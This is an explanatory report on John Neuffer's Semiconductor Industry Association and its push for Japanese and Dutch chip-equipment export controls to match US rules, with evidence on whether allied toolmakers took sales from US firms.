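# John Neuffer on coordinating chip export controls with Japan and the Netherlands

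## Who is John Neuffer, and what did the US, Dutch and Japanese rules restrict?

John Neuffer is an American trade-policy specialist who led the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chip industry's trade association, from January 2015 until the autumn of 2026. Under Neuffer, SIA argued that US export controls on chip technology for China can work only if the other countries that make such technology, above all Japan and the Netherlands, impose comparable ones. Export controls require exporters by law to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The United States acted alone when it introduced broad controls on chips and chipmaking machines on 7 October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands followed with narrower rules in 2023.

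Before he came to the chip industry, Neuffer lived in Japan for eleven years and spent nine years as a political analyst at the Mitsui Kaijyo Research Institute in Tokyo, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's biography, *John Neuffer*. He then spent more than seven years at the Office of the US Trade Representative, over five of them as the deputy assistant responsible for Japan, and later ran global policy at the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group. The association announced his appointment as president and CEO in December 2014 in *John Neuffer Named President & CEO of SIA*. He announced his retirement in January 2026, and the trade publication I-Connect007 reported that Michael Robbins would succeed him on 1 October.

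SIA represents 99% of the US semiconductor industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of non-US chip firms, according to its own figures in Circuits Assembly's *John Neuffer to Retire as SIA President and CEO* (2026). Its board chair for 2026 is Lisa Su, chief executive of AMD, which designs AI chips. The association therefore has a direct commercial interest in the rules. When a control binds only US companies, they lose sales in China, and foreign rivals that pick up those sales can spend the proceeds on better products. Matching controls abroad stop rivals from gaining this advantage, but the US companies still lose the sales. So SIA has a reason to want allied controls and also a reason to want fewer controls. The two can be hard to tell apart, because asking Washington to wait for its allies also means asking it to delay its own controls. The non-US members complicate this somewhat, since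 matching controls in their home countries could restrict them too. Toolmakers, the companies that build chipmaking machines, have a separate global association, SEMI, which represents the chip manufacturing supply chain.

### Why the machines matter

Large AI models run on many advanced chips. A country that cannot buy these chips can try to make them, but it needs machines that only a few companies in the world can build. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the controls, gave this as its reason for restricting equipment. BIS (2023) argued that AI built on advanced chips would speed up military planning and logistics and support electronic warfare and signals intelligence.

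Factories build chips in layers on a disc of silicon. Deposition machines lay down a thin film, lithography machines project a pattern onto it with light, etching machines cut the pattern into the film, and process-control machines check the result. The cycle repeats many times, so a factory that lacks one type of machine cannot skip that step.

No single country makes the full set of chipmaking tools. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in the weeks after the three governments reached their understanding, describes US companies as the exclusive or dominant suppliers of several categories of deposition, etching and process control tools. Dutch and Japanese companies held more than 99% of the world market for lithography steppers and scanners in 2019, and the Dutch company ASML leads that market. Japan dominates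 the tools that coat and develop the light-sensitive layer on the wafer, and the electron-beam tools that make the patterned plates used in lithography. It also excels in ultra-pure chemicals and materials.

The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). The next best use immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV), in which water between the lens and the wafer sharpens the image. China could make neither kind of machine at a commercial level. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the US machines it had lost access to if it worked alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The case for bringing in the allies depends heavily on this expert estimate.

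### Four ways to control an export

The US rules combine four legal instruments, which differ in what triggers the need for a licence.

- A list-based control applies to any item that matches a published technical description. Example: a machine that electroplates wafers with cobalt is on the US list, so its maker needs a licence whichever Chinese factory orders it.
- An end-use control applies because of what the item will do, even if the item is on no list. Example: an ordinary etching machine needs a licence if it is going to a Chinese factory that makes 14-nanometre chips, but not if it is going to one that makes 28-nanometre chips.
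- The US-person rule applies to people and companies, whatever the origin of the goods. Example: under the 2022 version, an American engineer needed a licence to service a Japanese machine at an advanced Chinese factory.
- The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods that foreigners make abroad with US technology. Example: a factory in Taiwan that runs on US machines needs a US licence to supply certain advanced chips for a Chinese supercomputer.

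The first instrument is the easiest for another government to copy, because that government can adopt the same technical descriptions. The other three are harder to copy because an end-use control requires the exporter to find out what a customer's factory makes, and the last two depend on authority over foreign transactions that few governments claim.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set out the first US rule. The equipment controls took effect on 7 October, the US-person rule on 12 October, and the controls on advanced chips and supercomputers on 21 October. The equipment controls were aimed at factories making logic chips (processors) at 16 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, or storage memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more.

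BIS listed eleven types of machine used only for such advanced production, and required a licence to sell them to anyone in China. It restricted the much larger class of machines that make both old and new chips according to their end use. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, whose 14-nanometre facilities faced refusal on both classes of machine, while its 28-nanometre facilities could still buy the general-purpose one.

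Washington then negotiated through the winter and reached an agreement with Japan and the Netherlands in late January 2023. None of the three governments published it, probably for fear of Chinese retaliation. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", since details remained open. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the allies would restrict advanced lithography equipment and prevent their companies from backfilling, or making the sales that US companies had given up. Without a published text, nobody outside the three governments can check whether the later national rules delivered everything the allies had promised.

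The Dutch side became public first, on 8 March 2023, when the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, wrote to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023) that the Netherlands would control the most advanced immersion DUV lithography and certain deposition technology. Schreinemacher would have preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral regime for goods with both civilian and military uses. But Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so the minister thought agreement unlikely and chose a national list.

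The regulation followed on 30 June and took effect on 1 September 2023. The Dutch government based it on an EU provision that lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. CSIS had expected the government to use a narrower provision about weapons of mass destruction. Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), the text in the Dutch government gazette, covers lithography machines, three kinds of deposition equipment, protective membranes for EUV patterns and the equipment to make them, and related software and technology.

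The line through ASML's product range comes from two numbers. One is the smallest feature that a machine can print, which the regulation calculates as

smallest feature = (wavelength of the light × K) ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and K is a constant that the regulation sets at 0.25. A machine is caught if the answer is 45 nanometres or less and it also meets the second test. A typical immersion machine has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, which gives about 36 nanometres. The Wassenaar list used a K of 0.35, and on that formula the same machine came out at about 50 nanometres and escaped. A change in one constant thus brought a whole generation of machines within reach.

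The second number is the error with which a machine aligns a new pattern on one it printed earlier. The 2023 regulation covered only immersion machines with an error of 1.50 nanometres or less. ASML had expected a limit of this kind. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), issued on the day of the minister's letter, ASML took "most advanced" to mean its NXT:2000i and later models, and expected no material effect on its financial outlook. It added that sales of its EUV machines had been restricted since 2019. The other Dutch toolmaker affected was ASM, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*.

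Japan issued its rule on 23 May 2023, a date the trade monitor Global Trade Alert also records, and the rule took effect on 23 July. It added 23 items to the Japanese control list, covering cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection. The Japanese list was therefore wider than the Dutch one, as expected, since Japan's toolmakers work at more stages of production.

On 17 October 2023 BIS released a revision of its equipment rule, effective a month later. The revision added machine types and moved the original eleven into existing list categories so that companies elsewhere could comply more easily. Some companies had complained that foreign suppliers already sold certain listed machines. One pointed out that factories had used tungsten deposition equipment for 90-nanometre chips for more than two decades, and BIS made that entry more precise. BIS also loosened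 the US-person rule for Americans working for companies from closely allied countries.

The revision also affected lithography machines made in the Netherlands. US export controls normally don't apply to a foreign-made machine if its share of US parts is small. BIS cut that permitted share to zero for immersion lithography machines with an alignment error between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, so a single US component could bring one under US control. These machines were slightly less precise than those the Dutch rules covered.

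The Dutch later took over the controls on that class of equipment. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) announced a wider DUV control from 7 September 2024, and Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added inspection and measuring tools and more deposition equipment from 1 April 2025. Part of the Dutch list moved into the EU-wide list on 15 November 2025, as Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) records, and the rest stayed national. Japan also widened its list in 2024, including by adding electron microscopes for examining chips. The MATCH Act, a US bill, would go much further. The Dutch trade minister objected to it in November 2026, according to Quell's *Trade minister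 hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026).

### What a licence requirement prohibits

Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rule names China. *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) described the Dutch rule as "country-neutral", and the rule covers exports to every destination outside the EU. Japan's rule also covers all destinations, but it has a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, which do not include China.

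A licence requirement prohibits shipping without permission, so its effect depends on how officials review applications. The US rule states its review policy. Sales of listed machines to companies headquartered in China face a "presumption of denial", which CSIS calls effectively a ban. Officials decide case by case on sales to factories in China that belong to companies from trusted countries. Shortly after the 2022 rule, Taiwanese and South Korean companies received one-year authorisations to keep equipping their factories in China.

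The Dutch government has announced no such presumption. Its officials weigh the product, its possible uses, the end user and the destination for each application, and may attach conditions to a licence or withdraw it later on security grounds. The 2023 regulation came with a forecast of only 24 applications at the outset and 20 a year after that. Derk Jan Eppink, a member of parliament, asked whether a clear dividing line would work better. The minister, Schreinemacher, replied that the risk differs from one transaction to the next, even within the same country (*Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel*, 2023).

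Outsiders nonetheless expected the Dutch to refuse licences to export the listed machines to China. Law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *The Netherlands joins the U.S. in restricting semiconductor exports to China*, predicted this, and Bits&Chips reported the same expectation. CSIS warned that the Dutch government might adopt a presumption of denial without publishing it. Two governments with identical lists can therefore run quite different controls, and the published texts alone do not show how much they differ. The difference in rules on end use and US persons, though, was clear from the start. One company told BIS that no ally had put comparable limits on its own citizens' work for advanced Chinese factories, and SIA later criticised this gap.

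## What did Neuffer and his association ask of the allies?

Neuffer appears to have made no public remark about the Dutch or Japanese equipment restrictions. His reported comments are about the Chinese market and US policy. He told Bloomberg that China was "our biggest market" and that it was up to the government to set national security priorities, according to the South China Morning Post's *China still a ‘huge market’ for US chip companies despite risks*. China Daily, citing the New York Times, reported his warning that escalating controls put the US industry's competitiveness at risk. Neuffer was in Beijing on 1 September 2023, the day the Dutch regulation took effect. He told an interviewer there that he hoped Washington and Beijing could "get to a better place where there's less tension", as Caixin's *Better Sino-U.S. Relations Vital for Chip Sector Growth, Industry Chief Says* (2023)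 reported.

Neuffer came closest to the subject in an interview with Investment Reports (2025), where he said in general terms that coordinating with allies strengthens the global chip supply chain. Mobile World Live's *SIA chief slates latest US AI chip curbs* quotes a statement from that same month in which he complained of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors", but he was talking about AI chips. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) hosted him in July 2025 for a conversation on cross-border tensions in the industry, but its published summary does not mention allied controls.

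The position on Japan and the Netherlands is therefore that of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) under Neuffer's leadership, and it comes from unsigned statements, legal filings and remarks by other staff. SIA took an interest in allied rules before the broad US controls existed. Its *SIA Response to RFI on U.S. EU Export Control Cooperation* (2022), from that January, surveyed the export control systems of nine chip-producing economies, including both countries. Its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022), issued on 7 October, urged Washington to apply the new rules "in collaboration with international partners". Four weeks later Jimmy Goodrich, SIA's vice president for global policy, said the rules would make US companies less competitive unless allies adopted similar ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Semiconductor Export Restrictions Could Harm U.S. Companies,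 Industry Says* (2022).

### The argument of January 2023

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) set out its position in full in comments to BIS dated 13 January, about two weeks before the three governments reached their understanding. It praised the administration's efforts to bring allies in and accepted that BIS had seen an urgent need to act. But it asked BIS to persuade the allies not only to copy a list of machines but also to control what their own citizens and companies did for advanced Chinese fabs, as the United States already did.

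SIA wrote that companies outside the US rules could already export to China most of the items and services that US companies no longer could, or would be able to eventually. China would still get the technology, and its new suppliers could spend the income that US companies had lost on research to overtake them. SIA concluded that without similar allied controls "soon", the US rule would become "both ineffective and counterproductive".

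SIA supported the last step with figures on how the industry pays for research. Overseas customers accounted for more than 80% of US semiconductor sales, and China for 36% of US chip revenue in 2021. Among US industries, only pharmaceuticals and biotechnology spent a larger share of sales on research. These figures show why SIA's members care about China. But they cover the whole chip industry, while the allied restrictions of 2023 applied to chipmaking machines, so the figures don't measure how much a toolmaker would lose to a Japanese competitor.

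SIA also argued that the allies already had much of the legal power they needed. Since the early 1990s the United States and its allies had created "catch-all" controls, which let a government require a licence for unlisted goods or services if they would support weapons of mass destruction. SIA cited two articles of the Dutch Strategic Services Act and a set of provisions under Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Because these powers concerned weapons programmes, Japan and the Netherlands could use them against a chip factory only if they accepted that advanced chip production in China in itself supports such weapons. A year later SIA acknowledged that neither country's powers reached as far as the US rules.

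SIA also appealed to US law, calling allied coordination a statutory requirement. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the president to "seek to secure the cooperation of other governments" in imposing consistent controls, and in it Congress recognised that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective. But the Act does not make controls depend on getting that cooperation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the same view in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), its revised equipment rule, replying that the law allows controls before formal multilateral agreement when national security warrants them. BIS said it was acting in anticipation of agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Russia can block decisions there, so this reply offered little to a company losing sales in the meantime.

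SIA had a fallback in case the allies refused. BIS should then adopt a temporary policy of licensing US companies to sell and provide services in China when

- the use was civil,
- no other US prohibition applied, and
- foreign suppliers outside US jurisdiction could readily provide a comparable substitute, in both quantity and quality.

The reasoning is that if such a licence is refused, a US company loses the sale but the Chinese customer isn't deprived of anything. The first condition is the weak point. BIS justified its controls partly by China's policy of military-civil fusion, which it said deliberately blurs the line between commercial sectors and military programmes. If that is right, a Chinese factory's assurance that its chips are for phones is weak evidence that the military won't use them. SIA said it was aware of this concern but did not explain how officials should tell a civil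 use from a military one.

SEMI, the toolmakers' association, sent BIS its own comments on 31 January 2023, after news of the deal with Japan and the Netherlands broke. It welcomed the agreement. But Freifeld (2023) reported in *Dutch, Japanese curbs on chip equipment to China may not be tough* that SEMI warned allied restrictions on specific tools would be "largely ineffective" without broader controls on the fabs making advanced chips. The allies would also have to stop their engineers from supporting those fabs. Otherwise, SEMI wrote, advanced production could continue with existing equipment, Chinese-made equipment and uncontrolled items, helped by non-US expertise. As its own fallback, SEMI proposed that if the allied controls were weaker, Washington should license more equipment for Chinese customers without military ties, taking foreign availability into account. The two associations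 had identified the same gap before either ally published its rules.

### What the shared list left out

The Japanese and Dutch rules were both in force by the autumn of 2023, but the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) still objected to unilateral controls. Its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2023), issued on 17 October when BIS announced its revision, said that "overly broad, unilateral controls" encourage overseas customers to look elsewhere. It urged the administration to strengthen coordination with allies so that all companies faced a level playing field, but it did not name Japan or the Netherlands. SEMI (2023) also warned that day of "the risks of unilateral and broad controls", but its brief statement made no request about allies.

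The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) gave its fullest assessment of the allied restrictions on 17 January 2024. It credited BIS with "well-meaning efforts" but said the results "fall well short of the rhetoric". The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had agreed on a list of equipment that needed a licence for China, but SIA called the US end-use controls and the US-person rule "completely unilateral". It wrote that no other government prohibited its citizens or companies from supporting advanced chip production in China, servicing the tools used for it, or exporting unlisted items to help China build its own unlisted chipmaking equipment.

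Suppose a Chinese fab that makes 14-nanometre processors wants an ordinary etching machine that is on no country's control list. A US and a Japanese toolmaker both offer one, at the same price and quality. The US company needs a licence to sell the machine because of what the fab produces, and further permission to send engineers to install, maintain and repair it. The Japanese company, if its machine falls outside US jurisdiction, can ship without a licence and service the machine for as long as the fab uses it. A buyer who expects to use the machine for years has good reason to choose the Japanese one, even if Washington might eventually approve the US sale.

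Neither company would need a licence if the fab made only older chips, and both would need one if the machine were on the shared list. The asymmetry SIA described therefore applies to tools that are not on the list but are sold to advanced fabs, and to the work of maintaining them. SIA also named South Korea, Taiwan and Israel as places whose companies could make such sales, and those companies could still do so even if Japan and the Netherlands matched the American controls exactly.

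Servicing remained a gap long after the filing. In February 2025, US officials were still talking to the Japanese and Dutch governments about stopping Tokyo Electron and ASML engineers from maintaining equipment in China, according to *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China* (Hawkins, Koc and Leonard, 2025).

### Five conditions for a level playing field

SIA asked BIS to work "quickly and aggressively" to convince the allies to adopt comparable controls and listed five things that participating governments should have in common.

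1. **The same controlled items.** A machine that needs a licence in one country would need one in all of them. The shared list came close to this, but not all the way. In January 2024 Washington was claiming control over some Dutch lithography machines that the Dutch list did not yet cover.
2. **The same licence exceptions and general licences.** These let companies ship a controlled item without applying each time. If one government grants a general permission where another requires an application for every shipment, companies with identical products face different delays.
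3. **The same licensing policy.** Officials would judge applications by the same standard. With a US presumption of denial and a Dutch case-by-case review, the same application could fail in Washington and succeed in The Hague.
4. **The same end-user and end-use controls.** This would remove the Japanese company's advantage in the etching example. It would also require allies to match the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations that suppliers may not deal with freely. SIA wrote that the allies had no equivalent.
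5. **A "no undercut" rule.** If one government refused a licence, another would not approve a sale that defeated the refusal. Tokyo, for example, could not license a comparable Japanese machine for a fab that Washington had just turned down.

The fifth condition depends on the others. A government can avoid undercutting another's refusal only if the sale needs its permission, so the rule would not cover the unlisted etching machine unless Japan also had an end-use control. The rule would also require governments to tell one another about their refusals and, in effect, to give one another a veto over some of their exporters' sales.

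The fourth would probably be the hardest to run, because exporters often can't tell what a Chinese fab makes. SIA had raised this problem in its January 2023 comments and asked BIS to publish a list of the fabs the rules covered. It pointed out that two exporters investigating the same customer might reach different conclusions. Allied governments could also have copied a published list. BIS replied that it also preferred to name companies where possible and would add more to the Entity List, but that the list could never be complete. Exporters would still have to investigate customers themselves.

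SIA did not include enforcement among the five conditions, so governments could meet them all on paper even if one inspected shipments closely and another barely inspected them.

### The concession on foreign availability

BIS responded to the complaint about substitutes in its October 2023 revision, saying that licence reviews would now consider an item's end use and how replaceable it was. According to SIA, officials would presume approval, instead of denial as before, if the applicant could show that a foreign-made item performed the same function. This was close to the fallback SIA had requested nine months earlier.

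SIA appreciated the "spirit" of the change but said it would still leave US companies at a disadvantage. A US company and its customer would have to handle the paperwork for a licence application, while a foreign competitor could ship without applying. Many companies had waited years for licences, and preparing thousands of applications was expensive. A buyer therefore has a reason to choose another supplier even if the US company will probably get its licence. SIA didn't say how many sales were lost this way, but the mechanism is plausible, since a fab that is installing a production line can't leave a gap in it while officials in Washington consider an application.

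Finally, SIA wrote that the end-use controls and the limits on US support were "arguably unnecessary" now that the United States had published controls on the most advanced equipment. Yet in the same filing, SIA urged the allies to adopt those end-use controls and support limits. If they are unnecessary, the simplest way to put US companies on equal terms with their allied competitors is for Washington to drop them.

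### Stricter allied rules or looser US ones?

SIA's two criticisms of the US rule, that it is ineffective and that it is counterproductive, depend on different assumptions about foreign substitutes. A US company loses income whenever it has to give up a sale, but a rival gains that income only if it has a close substitute for that product. For the rule to be ineffective, China must be able to replace every US machine it cannot do without, because an advanced fab needs a complete set of machines. A US company could lose a sale to the maker of the Japanese etching machine, but the fab still could not expand if it lacked another machine that only US companies make.

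CSIS wrote that the eleven types of equipment on the original US list had no foreign substitute, but comments to BIS suggested that foreign suppliers had, or could have, equipment under four of the eleven entries. BIS dropped one of these four after a commenter explained that it also covered machines widely used to make older chips, such as those at 65 nanometres. The commenters had an interest in shorter lists, but BIS's decision suggests that they were at least partly right. If a machine has no foreign substitute, a US control can work without allies until somebody develops one.

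As evidence that the controls were ineffective, SIA said China was making progress "despite U.S. and allied restrictions" and cited press reports of a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip in a Huawei phone. This is weak evidence for allied alignment in particular, because the chip appeared in the late summer of 2023, only weeks after the Japanese rule took effect, and Chinese fabs could keep using equipment they already owned, as SEMI had noted.

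The two allies also matter for different reasons. An Ki-hyun, executive director of South Korea's chip industry association, said in The Asia Business Daily's *US Semiconductor Association* that the Netherlands has a monopoly and that the real competitor of US toolmakers is Japan. A Dutch refusal to sell an advanced lithography machine makes the controls more effective, but it does not protect a US sale, because no US company offers an equivalent. Japanese toolmakers compete with US ones much more directly, so the complaint about lost income is mostly about Japan.

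Chinese toolmakers complicate matters further, because no allied government can restrict them. SIA argued that limits on servicing were pushing Chinese makers of older chips to replace Western machines with Chinese ones. If so, similar limits in Japan and the Netherlands would put the same pressure on buyers of their machines. US companies would lose less business to Tokyo Electron, but Chinese toolmakers might gain more. This part of SIA's case supports narrowing controls everywhere rather than extending the US ones.

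The five conditions require governments to have the same rules but do not specify how strict those rules should be. In January 2023 SIA wanted the allies to tighten their controls first, and Washington to license more exports if they would not. In its 2024 filing SIA repeated the first request but not the second, although it questioned whether the US end-use controls were still needed. The standing principles in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Export Control* lean further towards loosening. They call for multilateral controls, but for no controls where foreign suppliers have the capability, except on the most dangerous munitions. Li (2023) reported in *Chinese Chip Industry Association Cautions Against U.S. Export Controls* that in July 2023 SIA asked the administration to hold off on further restrictions until it had consulted industry and experts more widely on whether they were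 narrow, clear and "fully coordinated with allies". This would make allied agreement a condition for new US controls, so a single reluctant ally could block them.

An unnamed South Korean industry official told The Asia Business Daily that Washington could not realistically demand equal rules from every ally. The official thought US companies were probably using the 2024 filing to express dissatisfaction with their own government because they could not openly ask to sell to China. In fact, SIA had asked for licences to sell to China in a public filing a year earlier. But the official had a point about the incentives. A US toolmaker gains more from permission to sell to a Chinese fab than from a rule that stops its Japanese rival from doing so, and SIA could use the same argument to ask for both.

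## Did foreign competitors take the sales that US toolmakers gave up?

Allied toolmakers probably took some sales from US companies, but the published evidence does not show how many. US, Japanese and Dutch companies all sold much more to China in the two years after October 2022, because Chinese chip factories were buying machines so quickly. The complaint about lost sales is that US toolmakers lost market share in China, that allied toolmakers gained it, and that the gap between US and allied rules caused the shift. US companies could have lost share to Chinese companies instead, or to allied ones for reasons unrelated to the rules.

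Suppose Chinese factories spend $10 billion on machines in one year and $20 billion the next:

| Suppliers | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| US | $5 billion (50%) | $8 billion (40%) |
| Allied | $4 billion (40%) | $8 billion (40%) |
| Chinese | $1 billion (10%) | $4 billion (20%) |

US companies' revenue rises by 60% but is $2 billion lower than it would have been at their old market share. Allied companies double their revenue without gaining share, so they don't backfill the lost US sales. Chinese companies gain all the share that US companies lose. Sales growth alone therefore doesn't show whether the controls harmed US companies or benefited Japan.

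### The industry's figures

SEMI reported share losses of 20% at some firms by January 2023, three months after the US rules took effect. This is early evidence of harm, but SEMI is an interested party, and losses at some firms do not establish an industry average.

The Semiconductor Industry Association cited a figure showing that Chinese companies won 47.25% of the equipment tenders held by Chinese foundries, or contract chip factories, from January to August 2023. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a November 2024 CSIS study by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, traces the figure to the brokerage Huatai Securities. The figure measures only the share won by Chinese companies, so it does not support the claim that Japanese or Dutch companies gained.

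Winning 47% of tenders does not mean receiving 47% of the money. Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which CSIS published in the same month, put the Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 9.6% by value in 2023. Allen also cited an estimate of 15% from the research firm Bernstein. Reinsch and colleagues gave a domestic share of 40% for 2023, up from 21% a year earlier. The two CSIS studies thus differ by a factor of about four on a number central to the dispute. Part of the gap may come from counting tools in one case and dollars in the other, since Chinese tools are cheaper and a single advanced lithography machine can cost more than $100 million.

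China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from 24% to 43% in a year. This seems to be the most direct evidence that an allied competitor took US companies' sales, but it doesn't measure the Japanese company's share of the Chinese market. The same change would have occurred if its Chinese sales had grown to 2.4 times their earlier level while sales elsewhere stayed flat, or if sales elsewhere had fallen 58% while Chinese sales stayed flat. Allen's data show that Tokyo Electron and its US competitors all grew faster in China than elsewhere.

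### What the companies' accounts show

Allen took Chinese revenue figures from the financial reports of the world's six largest toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron and Advantest of Japan. The three US companies' combined revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. ASML and the two Japanese companies also grew faster in China. Reinsch and colleagues report that by the first quarter of 2024, Chinese buyers accounted for 45% of major Western toolmakers' revenue, nearly double the share a year before.

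These numbers show that US sales to China did not collapse, but US companies could still have lost market share. Companies told Reinsch and colleagues that their Chinese sales would have grown considerably more if customers had not been replacing them. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, written two years after the first rule, judged that the controls had reduced revenue only a little at chipmakers and more at toolmakers. Even so, Applied Materials, the largest US toolmaker, reported record total revenue and a fifth consecutive year of growth in its *2024 annual report* (2024).

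US trade statistics suggest larger losses than the companies' accounts do, but they can mislead because they leave out sales from factories abroad. In 2016 the three US companies' equipment sales to China were 1.1 times the value of US exports of such equipment to China. The ratio was 1.5 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2024, by CSIS's estimate, as US companies increasingly supplied China from factories in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Industry sources told Allen that much of this began as a legal way around controls that applied only to shipments from US soil. When KLA ships a machine from Singapore instead of California, US exports fall and American factories lose work, but KLA hasn't lost the sale to a foreign competitor.

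### Did allied suppliers gain?

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by four economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, provides the most careful evidence that foreign competitors took these sales. The economists recorded every Chinese organisation added to three US export control lists, including the Entity List, and used a database to identify the listed companies' suppliers. They then compared each affected US supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer, from three years before a listing to three years after it.

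The affected US suppliers' revenue fell 8.6% relative to the comparison group, and employment fell about 7%. Their share prices dropped an average of 2.5% more than expected from market movements, a combined loss of $130 billion across 156 companies. The suppliers did not make up for the loss by finding new customers in the United States or in friendly countries.

To study suppliers outside the United States, the economists used accounts from 7,591 companies. Suppliers in allied or friendly economies, including the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, had revenue about 14% to 17% higher than comparable companies after their Chinese customers were listed. Among all non-US suppliers, the increase was only 3% to 5% and statistically weak. This pattern fits backfilling, because allied companies make the closest substitutes for US technology. SIA argues that lost US sales pay for rivals' research,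 but the economists found no clear rise in the allied suppliers' earnings relative to their assets.

The study has serious limits as evidence about toolmakers. It covers every industry with a listed customer, and most of the listed companies work in telecommunications, transport and electronics. Its accounts for US companies end in 2022, so it mainly measures the effect of listing individual companies, not the countrywide equipment rules of October 2022. It also measures the allied suppliers' total revenue, not their sales to China. In their February 2025 revision, *Securing Technological Leadership?*, the economists described the evidence of extra purchases from non-US firms as "suggestive".

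They cite ASML as a supplier that Chinese companies turned to when the United States restricted chip technology. But ASML has no American competitor in lithography, so no American company could have lost those orders to it.

A second group of economists, Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi, focused on chipmaking machines in *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference. They used monthly trade records from January 2021 to December 2023 to compare Japan's exports of these machines to China with its exports to the 42 countries and territories that have a simpler licensing procedure, and with its exports of similar machinery that Japan did not control.

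After the US rules of October 2022, Japanese exports of chipmaking machines to China were about 30% higher than expected from the comparison. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether Japanese firms took the sales that US toolmakers gave up, and it is inconclusive. The increase was weakly significant in one version of the calculation and not significant in two stricter versions. In the economists' separate analysis of Chinese import records, purchases from Japan did not increase significantly after the US rules in any version.

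The clearer result is stranger. Once Japan's own controls took effect in July 2023, its exports of chipmaking machines to China rose to about 70% to 78% above the level the comparison would predict. Japan records all these machines under a single trade code, so growth in uncontrolled machines can hide a fall in controlled ones. Chinese records divide the machines into ten categories, which helps somewhat:

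- Imports from Japan of step-and-repeat aligners, a kind of lithography machine, rose to roughly five to eight times the expected level. Hayakawa and colleagues suggest that these were older models outside the controls, perhaps for making power chips for electric vehicles.
- Imports of Japanese machines for physical vapour deposition fell by about two-thirds.
- Imports of Japanese dry etching machines, a field in which Tokyo Electron competes with Lam Research and Applied Materials, did not change significantly.

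A residual category of "other machines" also grew. If Japanese companies had been taking US orders on a large scale in the second half of 2023, etching should have been one of the first categories to show it. The category figures can't settle whether they were, because they measure changes around Japan's rule, not the American one. But the largest increase was in lithography, where US toolmakers had almost no sales to lose. Imports of Dutch lithography equipment also rose, in one category to more than six times the expected level after the Dutch rule began. Hayakawa and colleagues attribute this to ASML's permission to keep shipping until the end of 2023.

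### Did unequal rules cause the shift?

The case that US rules shifted sales to foreign competitors depends mostly on interviews. Several US toolmakers told Reinsch and colleagues that they had rapidly lost share in Chinese foundries to suppliers from third countries. People in the industry also said foreign salespeople used the US rules as a selling point and warned Chinese buyers that Washington might restrict American suppliers further. One said a Japanese toolmaker was removing US components from its products, a practice known as design-out, and advertising the products as free of US jurisdiction. Allied companies may also be able to avoid their own governments' rules. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* notes that they can trade with China through overseas subsidiaries, because their governments have not copied the extraterritorial reach of the US controls.

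Testimony like this can show how a sale might be lost, but not how often that happens. The companies interviewed had an interest in looser US rules or stricter allied rules, and two US toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the study. Reinsch and colleagues acknowledged that the public data were too limited to measure the losses. They proposed that the Commerce Department survey US toolmakers about the shares of Chinese tenders won by US, Chinese and third-country companies. Such a survey would answer the question much better than the existing studies do.

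Some evidence suggests that distrust of Washington was itself a cause of US toolmakers' lost sales. Chinese factories reportedly preferred non-US suppliers even for machines that no rule covered, because they feared future restrictions. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a leading Chinese maker of storage memory, began a campaign to remove American technology in 2019, when no significant US export controls applied to the company. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign. US companies also withdrew further than the law required. Crosignani and colleagues found that affected suppliers ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list. Matching rules in Tokyo would make Japanese suppliers look riskier too, but would not reassure Chinese buyers about American ones.

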